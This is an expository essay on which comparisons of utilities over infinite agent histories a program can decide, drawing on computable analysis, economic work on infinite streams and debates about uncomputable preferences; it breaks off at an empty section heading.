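# When an algorithm can compare an agent's preferences over infinite histories

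## What is being compared, and what a program can do with real numbers

Decision theory describes an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a real number to each possible outcome. The agent prefers the outcome with the larger number and is indifferent between outcomes with equal numbers. For an agent with no fixed stopping time, the natural outcome to rank is a whole history, an infinite sequence of the agent's actions and the percepts it receives from its surroundings. The actions and percepts each come from a finite alphabet.

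A utility function on histories mathematically determines every comparison between them, but an agent that runs on a computer has to reach the answer by a finite calculation, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Computable analysis, the study of what algorithms can do with real numbers, establishes which of these comparisons a program can make. If a program can approximate two utilities as closely as required, it can confirm a strict preference whenever there is one, and it can always compare the two values to within a chosen margin. However, no single program can recognise indifference correctly in all cases.

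This also matters to philosophers. Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that a proposed norm of rationality does not bind real agents if no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) can satisfy it. The argument assumes that people and animals have no more reasoning power than a Turing machine. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to ask which preferences an agent could act on, as well as which ones a formula assigns to it.

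### A small example

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use a toy environment with two actions, 1 and 2, where each action gives a reward equal to its number. The reward at step t has weight 2^-t, so the weight halves at each step (a discount factor of 1/2). If we ignore the environment's one danger for now, the utility of a history is the weighted sum of its rewards, which equals 1 plus the sum of 2^-t over the steps t at which the agent chose action 2. Always choosing action 1 gives utility 1, and always choosing action 2 gives utility 2.

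A history that starts with action 2 and then repeats action 1 forever has utility 1 + 1/2. One that starts with action 1 and then repeats action 2 forever has utility 1 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is also 3/2. The two histories tie exactly, though they differ at every step. Summing the geometric series shows the tie, but a program might only read the histories action by action. After ten steps, it can place the first utility between 3/2 and 3/2 + 2^-10, and the second between 3/2 − 2^-10 and 3/2. Both ranges include 3/2 however far the program reads, so it can never tell from reading alone whether the first history is better or just as good.

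Agents mostly choose between policies, which are rules that give the next action for every finite past. The danger is that each time the agent takes action 2, the interaction ends with probability 1/2, before the reward arrives. Under the policy "always 2", the reward at step t arrives with probability 2^-t, so it contributes 2 × 2^-t × 2^-t to the expected total, and the sum over all t is 2/3. The policy "always 1" is safe and has value 1, so it is better. A program can confirm this easily because 1 and 2/3 are fractions.

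### Numbers that a program can approximate

Fractions cause no trouble because each has a finite description. *On the Computability of Finding Capacity-Achieving Codes* (Gkekas, Mitsiou and colleagues, 2025) codes a rational number as a sign, a numerator and a denominator, and compares two of them by cross-multiplying. The comparison is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the right answer.

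Most real numbers have no finite description, and the best a program can do is approximate them. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, trace this idea to Émile Borel, who around 1912 called a number computable if, for any n, one can obtain a rational that differs from it by at most 1/n. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made "can obtain" precise with his machines but asked for the number's digits, which he corrected in 1937. Suppose a program approximating some number keeps returning 1/2. The first binary digit depends on whether a later approximation is just above or just below 1/2, and waiting may never settle that. No algorithm turns every program for approximations into a program for digits, although any number that has one kind of program also has the other.

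The modern definition therefore uses approximations. A real number x is computable if some program, given any n, halts and returns a rational number within 2^-n of x. All fractions are computable, and so are π and e. As Lopez-Wild points out, there are only countably many programs, so most real numbers are not computable.

The definition needs the known error bound because a computable sequence of numbers can rise towards a finite limit that is not computable. Ernst Specker constructed such a sequence in 1949. One can be built by numbering all programs, having another program list those that halt as it discovers them, and adding 2^-k to a running total whenever program k is listed. The total rises and stays bounded. If its limit were computable, one could wait until the total came within less than 2^-k of the limit. Program k could not be listed after that, because adding 2^-k would take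 the total past the limit, so one would know whether program k halts. But Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

A number like Specker's limit is lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm approaches it from below but never gives a bound on the remaining gap. *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions* (2026) calls such numbers *left-computable* and notes that the difference between two of them may not be approximable from either below or above. This matters for preferences because comparing two values means looking at their difference. The difference is still limit computable, which means that an algorithm's successive guesses approach it, with no known time at which they are good enough. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) liken such an algorithm to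 an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer.

All these terms carry over from single numbers to utility functions. The program then finds the history on an infinite input tape, and at any moment it has read only a finite beginning of it. (For this reason every computable utility function is continuous.)

### Why exact comparison fails

For any program M, let x be 2^-t if M halts at step t, and 0 if M never halts.

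The number x is computable whether or not M halts. To approximate x within 2^-n, an algorithm runs M for n steps. If M halts at some step t, the algorithm returns 2^-t, which is exactly x. Otherwise it returns 0, which is correct if M never halts. If M halts later, x is at most 2^-(n+1), so the error is still within 2^-n. This procedure is the same for every M and always finishes.

But x is greater than 0 exactly when M halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether one computable real exceeds another could therefore decide whether any program M halts, by comparing x with 0. No algorithm can decide that for every M, so no algorithm can always make the comparison. Deciding equality is impossible too, since x equals 0 exactly when M runs forever. Gkekas and colleagues prove the result with a slightly different number. The result goes back to Rice's *Recursive real numbers* (1954), and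 Avigad and Brattka find its substance earlier, in Borel's remark that enough precision reveals any difference between two computable numbers, but that one does not know in advance how much is enough.

As Borel's remark suggests, a program can confirm that x is greater than y when it is. The program approximates both numbers within 2^-n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops when the approximation to x exceeds the approximation to y by more than 2 × 2^-n. The two errors add up to at most 2 × 2^-n, so x must be greater. The program eventually finds such a gap if x is greater, and otherwise runs forever. Strict inequality is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm it whenever it holds but may run forever when it does not. Equality is not even semi-decidable. If a procedure could confirm equality, a program could run it alongside the searches for x > y and y > x, and one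 of the three would always halt. Comparison would then be decidable, which it is not.

The order of the real numbers is only partially computable, however the numbers are represented. Konečný, Park and Thies (2022) cite this theorem of computable analysis in *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory*. The result of their order test is true, false or, when the two numbers are equal, a third value that stands for a computation that never ends.

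Gkekas and colleagues show that the maximum of two computable reals is computable, because the larger of two good approximations is a good approximation to the larger number. An agent can therefore compute the value of its best option to any precision, even if it cannot tell which option is best.

No single method works for all pairs of numbers, but every individual comparison is decidable in a thin sense. For a fixed pair, the first number is greater, the second is greater, or they are equal. Three trivial programs print these three answers, and one of them is right, even if nobody can say which. Someone with two particular histories may well prove that they tie, as with the geometric series above. But an agent that must compare whatever histories it meets needs the general method, which does not exist.

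### Counting oracles

Some questions about utilities are harder than the halting problem, and logicians classify them by difficulty using the arithmetical hierarchy. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. A second oracle does the same for programs that can use the first. A question's level depends on how many of these oracles a program needs to answer it, and on whether the program always halts or halts for only one of the two answers, yes or no.

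| Level | What a program needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-1 | No oracle, always halts (decidable) | Is one fraction greater than another? |
| Sigma-1 | No oracle, sure to halt only on "yes" (semi-decidable) | Is one computable real greater than another? |
| Pi-1 | No oracle, sure to halt only on "no" | Are two computable reals equal? |
| Delta-2 | One oracle, always halts | Any question from the rows above |
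| Sigma-2 and Pi-2 | One oracle, sure to halt only on "yes" (Sigma) or only on "no" (Pi) | Does a value approximable only from below reach 1? (Pi-2) |
| Delta-3 | Two oracles, always halts | Any question from the rows above |

Delta-2 coincides with limit computability. To test whether two real numbers are equal, a program can guess "equal" until it finds a difference, then switch to "unequal". The guess changes at most once, but an observer who still sees "equal" cannot tell whether it will change. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should lie at this level or below, because an ordinary machine cannot approximate anything higher, and an ideal that cannot be approximated would be useless as a guide to practice.

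The Pi-2 example shows how hard it can be to compare utilities that a program can approximate only from below. The example adds up 2^-i over all inputs i = 1, 2, 3, ... on which a given program halts. This sum is lower semicomputable, and it reaches 1 only if the program halts on every input. One halting oracle is enough to refute that the sum is 1, by finding an input on which the program runs forever, but it is not always enough to confirm it.

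Sources differ in what they mean by "computable". Leike and Hutter call a function computable if a program decides, for every argument and every fraction q, whether the value exceeds q. For a single number, this is equivalent to having a program that approximates it to any precision, but for a family of numbers it is a stronger condition, as Mostowski proved for sequences of reals. For example, one program can approximate all the numbers x above, but no program can decide for all of them whether x exceeds 0.

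Even the stricter demand does not rescue comparison. Let y be √2 + x. For any fraction q above √2, only finitely many halting times could lift y past q, so a bounded run of M settles whether y exceeds q, and for q below √2 the answer is always yes. The numbers y thus meet Leike and Hutter's condition, and so does √2, but deciding whether y exceeds √2 again means deciding whether M halts. (They also list subtraction among the operations that preserve their condition. Read literally this pair is a counterexample, since y − √2 is x.)

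### Comparison within a margin

An agent that can live with small mistakes escapes the difficulty. Choose a positive fraction ε as the margin. To compare two computable reals x and y:

1. Compute a fraction p within ε/2 of x and a fraction q within ε/2 of y.
2. If p is at least q, report that x is at least y − ε. Otherwise report that y is at least x − ε.

Both steps always finish, the first because x and y are computable and the second because p and q are fractions. The verdict is also always true. If p ≥ q, then x ≥ p − ε/2 ≥ q − ε/2 ≥ y − ε, and the other case is the same with the letters swapped. The procedure can therefore pick the smaller number only when the two differ by at most ε.

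For the two tied histories above and a margin of 0.01, reading eight actions of each is enough. The unread part of either history then leaves an uncertainty of at most 2^-8, or about 0.004, which is less than half the margin.

When two values are close, the verdict may depend on how the program approximates them. Suppose x and y are both exactly 1/2. One approximation routine may return 0.499 for x and 0.501 for y, and another the reverse. The winner then differs between the two routines, though both verdicts are true. Konečný and colleagues treat this as an essential feature of computing with reals. Their "soft comparison" runs the tests x < y + ε and y < x + ε in parallel and returns the result of whichever finishes first, so the same two numbers can yield different results on different occasions. If an agent compares values this way, its verdicts depend on its programs for the two values,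 not only on the values.

The comparison can also have three outcomes. *Defining Real Numbers as Oracles* (2023) uses a principle from constructive mathematics that for any reals x and y and any positive ε, one can establish that x < y, that y < x, or that they differ by less than ε. A program can do this by approximating each number within ε/5. If the approximations differ by more than 2ε/5, the order is certain. Otherwise, the numbers differ by at most 4ε/5. This form suits an agent that wants to distinguish a proven preference from a near-tie, though it never proves an exact tie.

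### Models in which comparison takes one step

Much of numerical analysis proceeds as if these problems did not exist. Blum, Shub and Smale formalized this practice in 1989 in *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers*. In their model, a machine holds each real number as a single entity rather than a string of digits, and it can add two such numbers, multiply them, or branch on an exact comparison in one step. For instance, when their simplest machine finds the whole-number part of x, the number of comparisons it makes is one more than the answer. Counting steps this way is a good way to judge Newton's method, where the number of iterations matters more than the handling of bits.

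The model is too powerful to describe what a computer could decide. Blum and colleagues give the example of a machine with a built-in real constant whose nth binary digit is 1 if n belongs to some chosen set and 0 otherwise. The machine decides membership by reading off the digits, and this works for any set of positive integers. If the set consists of the numbers of the programs that halt, the machine solves the halting problem. The one-step comparison would also be little help with histories. A utility such as the discounted sum above has infinitely many terms, and a machine that adds two numbers per step never finishes adding them, so it could use its exact comparison only if it were given the two completed sums.

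Exact real computation, the programming method that Konečný and colleagues work on, also lets a program treat reals as basic objects without introducing rounding errors. But its implementation uses approximations of guaranteed precision, and its test for x < y runs forever when x = y. Ordinary floating-point code always returns an answer, but it compares values rounded to a limited number of digits, so the answer is reliable for the original numbers only when they differ by more than the accumulated rounding error.

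## Deciding which kind of utility function you have

Which comparisons an agent can make depends on how much a prefix, a finite beginning of a history, determines about the utility. A long enough prefix determines a computable utility to any chosen precision. If the utility depends on whether some event ever happens, a prefix may determine it once the event has occurred, but not before. If the utility is a long-run average, no prefix determines anything about it.

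### Computable utilities

For any positive fraction ε, a program for a computable utility reads a finite prefix of a history, prints a fraction within ε of the history's utility, and halts. It would print the same fraction for every other history with that prefix, so the utilities of all these histories lie within 2ε of one another. The utility is therefore continuous, meaning that histories have close utilities if they share a long enough prefix.

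The length of the prefix that the program needs might seem free to grow without limit from one history to the next. With a finite alphabet it cannot. Fix ε, and call a prefix unfinished if the program asks for another symbol after reading it. Suppose there were unfinished prefixes of every length. There are only finitely many possible first symbols, so at least one of them begins infinitely many unfinished prefixes. Keep that symbol, choose a second symbol in the same way, then a third, and so on. These choices build an infinite history whose prefixes are all unfinished, and on that history the program would read forever. But the program halts on every history, so there must be some length N at which no prefix is unfinished. (Mathematicians know this argument as König's lemma.)

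Any two histories that agree on their first N steps therefore have utilities within 2ε of each other, which makes the function uniformly continuous. It is also bounded, because with ε = 1 the program prints only finitely many different fractions, and every utility is within 1 of one of them. An agent can find N by running the program on all prefixes of length 1, then 2, and so on, until it finishes on every prefix of a given length.

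You can show that a utility is computable by giving a rule for choosing N given ε and a way to calculate the utility to within ε from the first N steps. In the toy environment above, the steps after N can change the total by at most 2^-N, so seven steps fix the utility to within 0.01. To show that a utility is not computable, you can look for a history h and other histories that share longer and longer prefixes with h, but whose utilities all differ from that of h by at least a fixed amount.

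A utility function can pass that second test and still be uncomputable. One example is a weighted sum of rewards, each 0 or 1, in which the reward at step k has weight 2^-k if the kth program in a list of all programs halts, and 0 if it never does. The steps after N have a total weight of at most 2^-N, so the sum is continuous. The function is lower semicomputable, but anyone who could approximate it to any chosen accuracy could solve the halting problem, because the history whose only reward comes at step k has utility 2^-k if program k halts and 0 otherwise.

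The finite alphabet matters too. If a percept can be any whole number, the utility "the first percept" is computable but has no upper bound. Or let the first percept be n, and let the utility be 1 if the agent takes a particular action at step n and 0 otherwise. This utility is computable and bounded, but no single N is enough steps to determine it for every history.

### Continuity and impatience

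If a utility function is uniformly continuous, then for any ε > 0 there is a step after which nothing that happens changes the utility by more than ε. Sufficiently late events therefore cannot reverse a strict preference. If the utility of x exceeds that of y by d, there is an N such that any two histories that agree on the first N steps have utilities within d/3 of each other. Then x still has the higher utility however the two histories change after step N.

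This is impatience only in a weak sense. The weights do not have to shrink by a constant factor. A sum of bounded rewards with weights 1/t² is also computable, although it takes about 100 steps, compared with seven in the toy environment. The weights also do not have to shrink from the start. An agent could give no weight to its first thousand steps, and so prefer a reward at step 1001 to the same reward at step 1.

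Economists reached related conclusions from continuity, without bringing in computers. They study streams of consumption, with one number for each period. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, took up Böhm-Bawerk's idea that people prefer to have satisfactions sooner, and showed that simple postulates, including continuity, imply impatience for broad classes of consumption streams. Koopmans's utility function ranks whole streams, and only the order of its values matters, as HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains. The impatience therefore doesn't come from adding up discounted rewards.

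Whether a preference is continuous depends on which streams count as close. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) uses two notions of closeness. In the product topology, two streams are close if they nearly agree over a long initial stretch, which suits a program reading a tape. In the other, the distance between two streams is the largest difference in any single period. *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces* (Raut, 1986) credits Diamond with proving that if more is never worse under a preference, and the preference is continuous in the product topology, then it must show "eventual impatience". If there are finitely many possible rewards, every utility function is continuous under the single-period distance, because any two different streams are at least some fixed distance apart.

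Brown and Lewis (1978), in *Myopic Economic Agents*, asked which notions of closeness, or topologies, make every continuous preference myopic. A preference for stream x over stream y is myopic if the agent still prefers x after any third stream z is added to y, provided the addition starts late enough. Brown and Lewis identified the Mackey topology, which is finer than the product topology, as the finest standard topology that makes every continuous preference myopic. Raut adds that this limit matters for economics because Araujo had shown that with any finer topology (but still coarser than the single-period distance), one can construct an economy of two traders that has no competitive equilibrium.

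Continuity in the product topology demands more than myopia, as Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, show. Late changes must eventually stop affecting a strict preference even if the compensation grows with the delay. Ordinary discounting fails this condition when consumption has no upper limit. With a discount factor of 1/2, a bonus of 2^t in period t is worth 1 however late it arrives, so the discounted sum is not continuous in the product topology on such streams. On histories it is continuous, because a finite alphabet caps the reward at every step. (Andrade and colleagues also treat agents who ignore everything after a fixed period, which is the case of a bounded horizon.)

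Svensson remarked in 1980 that a continuity assumption for preferences over infinite streams also reflects a value judgement. Computability implies continuity, so requiring computable utilities must reflect one too. This requirement rules out every agent who values an event the same whenever it happens and thinks it worse if the event never happens.

### Utilities that depend on whether something ever happens

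Demski (2020) gives a simple example of this kind of preference in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. An agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, no matter when, and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, but if it waits every day, it ends up with −10. Demski takes the example from the procrastination paradox.

A history can be written as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program can search for the 1 and print 10 if it finds one. To compute the utility, it would also have to print a number close to −10 on the all-zero history after reading finitely many zeros, but then it would print the same number for a history in which the agent presses the button later. The utility is therefore not computable. Histories with a press on day 10, day 100 and day 1,000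 share longer and longer prefixes with the all-zero history, but their utilities are all 20 higher.

The trouble arises because delay is harmless. If never pressing is worth −10 and the utility is computable, then very late presses must be worth nearly −10 too. Giving a press on day t the value −10 + 20 × 2^-t meets this requirement, but that value starts at 0 on day 1 and then falls, so each day of waiting lowers the agent's utility.

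A program can still approximate the original button utility from below, by reporting −10 until it finds a press and 10 from then on. The report changes at most once. When a program reads two histories x and y side by side, it can confirm the following:

| Press in x? | Press in y? | True ranking | What a program can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie | The tie |
| Yes | No | x is better | x is at least as good as y |
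| No | Yes | y is better | y is at least as good as x |
| No | No | Tie | Nothing |

For computable utilities, a program can confirm every strict preference but has no general way to confirm a tie. Here, by contrast, it can never confirm a strict preference, because it would have to establish that one of the histories contains no press. It can confirm a tie once it has found a press in both histories.

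Allowing a margin does not help unless the margin is at least 20, the full range of the utility. Suppose a program always halted with a true verdict, either "x is at least y − 5" or "y is at least x − 5". Given two all-zero histories, it would answer after finitely many steps. Suppose it answers that x is at least y − 5. If we change y so that the agent presses the button on a day the program did not reach, the program still gives the same answer, which is now false.

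If the agent has programs that generate the two histories, a halting oracle can decide all four cases, because whether a program ever prints a 1 is a halting question. The comparison is then at level Delta-2.

Utilities that punish an event have the opposite structure. Suppose a history is worth −10 if the agent ever breaks a promise and 10 if it never does. A program can confirm that the agent has broken a promise but not that it never will, so it approximates this utility from above. Some utilities require one event to occur and another never to occur. A program's estimate of such a utility may rise and later fall, but it changes only a limited number of times, so the utility is limit computable.

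### The dispute over uncomputable preferences

Demski criticizes a view that the post calls "reductive utility", on which a rational agent's utility is a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the world. The function is meant to be computable because an agent has to be able to use its utility in calculations. Demski grants that a defender of this view might be glad to rule out the button preference, because doing so also rules out the procrastination paradox. The view rules out the St Petersburg gamble too, whose possible payoffs have no upper limit. But someone who finds the button preference reasonable has a reason to reject reductive utility instead.

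Demski's alternative is the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to events rather than to complete worlds. An event is anything the agent can consider, such as "I press the button this week". If an event E divides into two incompatible events A and B, coherence requires that U(E) × P(E) = U(A) × P(A) + U(B) × P(B). The framework doesn't require complete worlds to exist, since the agent may always be able to describe an event in more detail. So the agent needs to evaluate events and update those evaluations as it learns more, but it doesn't need a program that takes in an infinite history and returns its value.

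This is easy for the button. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to never pressing and 2^-(t+1) to pressing on day t. At the start, the expected utility is 0. After n days without a press, the probability that a press is still to come has fallen to 1/(2^n + 1), and the expected utility is 20/(2^n + 1) − 10, or about −7.8 after three days. A program can calculate all these fractions exactly, although the utility function is uncomputable. As Demski notes, such an agent would press the button at once.

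In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy doubts both the motive and the remedy. Kosoy asks whether anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and would prefer to understand the computable case thoroughly before generalizing. Kosoy also offers a counterexample to the remedy. A program M is chosen at random by flipping a coin for each bit of its code, and the button is pressed on day n exactly when M halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process, so the probability of any finite string of days is computable. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω, an uncomputable number. The expected utility is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too.

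The counterexample seriously weakens the claim that events are easier to evaluate than worlds. The expected utility in Demski's example was computable because the probabilities were convenient, and it becomes uncomputable with other probabilities that are just as easy to simulate. A computable utility avoids this problem because, to any given precision, it depends only on the first N steps, so its expected value is computable for every computable probability distribution. Demski could reply that an agent should not combine the button preference with beliefs like those in Kosoy's example. But that would also limit what a rational agent may believe and want, and the original complaint against reductive utility was that it imposes such limits. In the later discussion, Demski says the post set up a "false dichotomy" for illustration. Its separate points were that beliefs and utilities can both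 attach directly to events, and that uncomputable utilities then look less strange.

Redescribing the outcomes only moves the uncomputable step from the utility to the prediction of outcomes. If the only outcomes are "pressed at some time" and "never pressed", the utility is a table with two entries. But the agent observes one day at a time, so it can never confirm that the second outcome has occurred.

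Some commenters thought that this is where it belongs. People are often better at saying which outcomes they like than at working out which actions lead to them. A Go player can tell who has won a finished game without knowing which move in the middle keeps the win. One commenter proposed weakening the requirement from computable to enumerable. For example, an agent that gains 2 units of utility if a certain machine halts can confirm the gain by running the machine, though it may never learn that the gain will not come. Another commenter pointed out that if one machine halting can bring a gain, a different one halting can bring a loss. Utility then can't always be approximated from below, which leaves limit computability, where the agent may have to revise its guesses at any time.

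Logical induction is a more disciplined way to make those guesses. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, so that no feasible betting strategy can exploit them without limit. An agent could use it to keep an estimate of the utility of each machine's output. The estimate for a machine that halts would eventually be right, and machines with provably equal outputs would end up with equal estimates. The agent could stop at any point and name the option that looked best so far. Demski favours this approach as well, but concedes that it does not protect an agent from procrastinating. Where waiting brings some benefit, the agent could put off pressing the button forever while believing at every stage, coherently but falsely, that it will eventually press it.

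### Long-run averages and overtaking

Now suppose that each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the utility of a history is its long-run average reward, the limit of the average over the first t steps as t grows. If the averages don't converge, one can use the lowest level they keep returning to (the limit inferior), so that every history has a utility.

Suppose a program has read any prefix of length n. If all later rewards are 1, the average over t steps is at least (t − n)/t, which tends to 1. If they are all 0, the average is at most n/t, which tends to 0. A suitable mixture produces any value in between. So even after reading a million steps, the program cannot rule out any utility that was possible at the start. It cannot confirm that the average is above 0.1 or below 0.9, or that one history has a higher average than another. The same is true of a utility that depends on whether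 something happens infinitely often.

If the limit exists, the running averages approach it, so the utility is limit computable on such histories. But once the button is pressed, its estimate is recognizably final, whereas a running average never reaches such a point. For histories given by programs that generate them, the average exceeds a fraction q exactly when, for some fraction p above q and some step T, the running average stays at or above p at every step after T. Claims of this form, "there is a T such that for all later t", belong to level Sigma-2.

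An average also ignores any finite number of rewards. The streams 1, 1, 1, ... and 0, 1, 1, ... both average 1, though the first is better at one step and worse at none. The overtaking criterion avoids this by comparing running totals. In the form that Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, gives, stream x is better than stream y if and only if

there is a T such that for all t > T: x₁ + ... + x_t > y₁ + ... + y_t.

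The criterion ranks the first of those two streams above the second because the first stream's total is ahead by 1 from the start. The criterion is another "there is, for all" condition, and a program with a halting oracle can confirm that it holds for streams of fractions. For T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program uses the oracle to check whether a search for a later step at which x is not ahead would ever halt. It stops at the first T for which the search would never halt.

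Without the oracle, a program can neither confirm nor refute the condition in general. Let x have a reward of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, and let y have a single reward of 1 at step t + 1 if a program M halts at step t. Then x overtakes y exactly when M never halts. If x is instead zero at every step, y overtakes x exactly when M halts. Even with the oracle, a program cannot decide every case. Suppose x starts one unit ahead, and each time a given program prints a number, y gains 1 and x regains the lead one step later. Then x overtakes y exactly when the program prints only finitely many numbers, and a single halting oracle is not enough to decide this for all programs.

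The criterion also leaves some pairs unranked. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... have running totals of 1, 1, 2, 2, ... and 0, 1, 1, 2, ... The first is ahead at odd steps and tied at even steps, so neither stream stays ahead of the other.

### What an undiscounted ranking has to give up

Two conditions recur in economic work on ranking streams without discounting. Strong Pareto requires that x be better than y if x's reward is at least as high as y's at every step and higher at some step. Finite anonymity requires that rearranging finitely many rewards leave a stream equally good, so no step counts for more than another.

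Andrade and colleagues credit Diamond with discovering that conditions of this kind conflict with continuity. For histories, finite anonymity makes all streams with a single reward of 1 and zeros elsewhere equally good. As the reward moves later, these streams share longer and longer prefixes with the zero stream, so a continuous utility must give the zero stream the same value. But strong Pareto makes the zero stream worse, so no continuous utility, and therefore no computable one, can satisfy both conditions. In a paper for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans also stated that no utility function combines timing neutrality with the other reasonable postulates that all utility functions then in use had satisfied.

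Giving up continuity does not help. Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function whatever satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if the only rewards are 0 and 1. One can see this by counting:

1. List all fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with reward 1 at step n if q_n is less than r, and reward 0 otherwise.
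2. Let y(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) is better than x(r), so a utility function would leave a gap between their two values.
3. Take any larger number s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) has all the 1s of x(r) and infinitely many more. Finite anonymity lets us move the extra 1 in y(r) to one of these additional places if it is not there already. By strong Pareto, x(s) is then better than y(r).
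4. The gap for s therefore lies wholly above the gap for r. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps share one, so there would be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. There are not.

People who accept both conditions thus have no utility function to classify. They could still have a ranking, and the axiom of choice guarantees that a complete one exists, but it gives no rule for constructing one. Ord cites work by Zame (2007), Lauwers (2010) and Dubey (2011) showing that every ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity either leaves some pairs of streams unranked or requires the axiom of choice. Nobody can therefore write down a complete ranking of this kind explicitly. A program that compared any two streams would be an explicit description of one, so no such program exists.

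A more limited ranking compares only streams that differ at finitely many steps. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, considers preferences that treat all times alike and are separable, meaning that the steps where two streams agree don't affect how they compare. Pivato proves that every such preference compares two streams by summing their differences in utility over the steps where they differ. If these utilities are fractions and the agent knows a step after which the streams agree, it can compute this sum, so the comparison is decidable. If the agent knows only that such a step exists, it can keep a running total that eventually becomes correct, but it cannot tell when.

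### Ord's hyperreal values

Pivato adds a weak continuity condition to extend the ranking to all pairs of streams, using sums that can be infinite. Ord develops a method of this kind for reward streams, using hyperreal numbers as values. The hyperreals add infinite and infinitesimal numbers to the real numbers and obey the usual rules of arithmetic.

Every infinite sequence of real numbers represents a hyperreal number, and two sequences represent the same one if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A free ultrafilter is a consistent choice of which sets count as large. Every set that omits only finitely many positions is large, and for any other set, either the set or its complement is large. Ord assigns each stream the hyperreal number that its running totals represent. The stream 1, 1, 1, ... has totals 1, 2, 3, ..., which represent an infinite number that Ord writes as ω. The stream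 2, 2, 2, ... gets 2ω, and 0, 1, 1, ... gets ω − 1. A stream with a reward of 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 at all other steps, gets roughly the square root of ω.

The values satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Unlike overtaking, they also measure how much better one stream is than another, which an agent needs in order to weigh uncertain prospects. However, adding a neutral period with reward 0 before the stream 1, 2, 3, ... gives 0, 1, 2, ..., which is worth ω less, although the stream seems only to have been delayed. Ord accepts this as a consequence of strong Pareto, because lowering every reward in the original stream by 1 gives the same result.

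For some streams the value depends on the ultrafilter. In the alternating example above, the first stream leads by 1 at odd steps and by 0 at even steps. If the set of odd numbers is large, the first stream is better by exactly 1, and if the set of even numbers is large, the streams tie. Ord prefers to call one stream determinately better only if it is better under every free ultrafilter. A set is large under every free ultrafilter exactly when it omits only finitely many positions so, as Ord points out, the determinate ranking is the same as the ranking by overtaking. As with overtaking, a program can confirm the ranking with a halting oracle but in general not without one.

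The other option is to fix one ultrafilter, which gives a complete ranking. Nobody can specify such an ultrafilter, so no program can carry out the ranking. In the zero stream example, a stream with a reward of 1 at step t if M halts at step t, and zeros elsewhere, is better than the zero stream exactly when M halts, whichever ultrafilter one fixes. A program that could make this comparison for every M would therefore solve the halting problem. When the running totals follow known formulas, as with ω and 2ω, one can often settle a comparison by algebra. Ord thinks people who want only an ordering will usually find overtaking simpler.

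Ord's larger purpose is to rebut a common argument for discounting, which is that undiscounted totals become infinite and cannot be compared. The hyperreals do answer that argument. They do not answer the argument from computability, which would hold even if everyone agreed on how to add up an infinite stream. An agent that has to judge histories by reading finite prefixes must give late events little weight.

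### Discontinuity can remove the best option

A continuous utility on histories always has a maximum, because the set of all histories over a finite alphabet is compact. Andrade and colleagues mention the same advantage for economics, where budget sets are compact in the product topology, so a continuous utility has an optimum on them. A discontinuous utility may have no maximum.

Suppose an agent may act once, at a time of its choosing. Acting at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never acting is worth 0. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9, and acting at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever gives 0, the same as acting at step 1. The agent can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so there is no best policy. The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never acts, because histories in which it acts later and later approach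 this one and their values approach 1, but its own value is 0. If never acting were worth 1, the utility function would be continuous, and never acting would be the best policy.

The button utility is also discontinuous, but it has many best histories, since pressing the button on any day gives the full 10. Utilities that punish an event whenever it occurs always have a best history too. The existence of a best history depends on whether the utility can drop suddenly in the limit from values that were still rising.

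Koopmans met the same difficulty in a model of economic growth. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* reports that, under one way of weighting future generations, further delaying the reward for an initial sacrifice always increases utility.

An agent without a best policy can still choose a near-optimal one. For example, it can calculate in advance that acting at step 100 will bring it within 0.01 of the upper limit of 1. But it has to keep to that plan. Acting at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, while waiting could still bring a value arbitrarily close to 1. If the agent compares these two options again at every step, it will always wait and end up with 0.

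## Comparing two histories exactly or within a margin

No program can compare every pair of computable real numbers, but an agent may not need to. It only has to compare the numbers its own utility function gives to histories, which is easy for some utility functions. For example, if a history has utility 1 when the agent starts with action 1, and 0 otherwise, a program can rank any two histories exactly after reading one symbol of each. Exact comparison is possible only for utilities with a bounded horizon, meaning they ignore everything after some fixed step. With any other computable utility, including every discounted sum, an agent that wants an answer every time has to settle for comparing histories within a margin.

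### Exact comparison requires a bounded horizon

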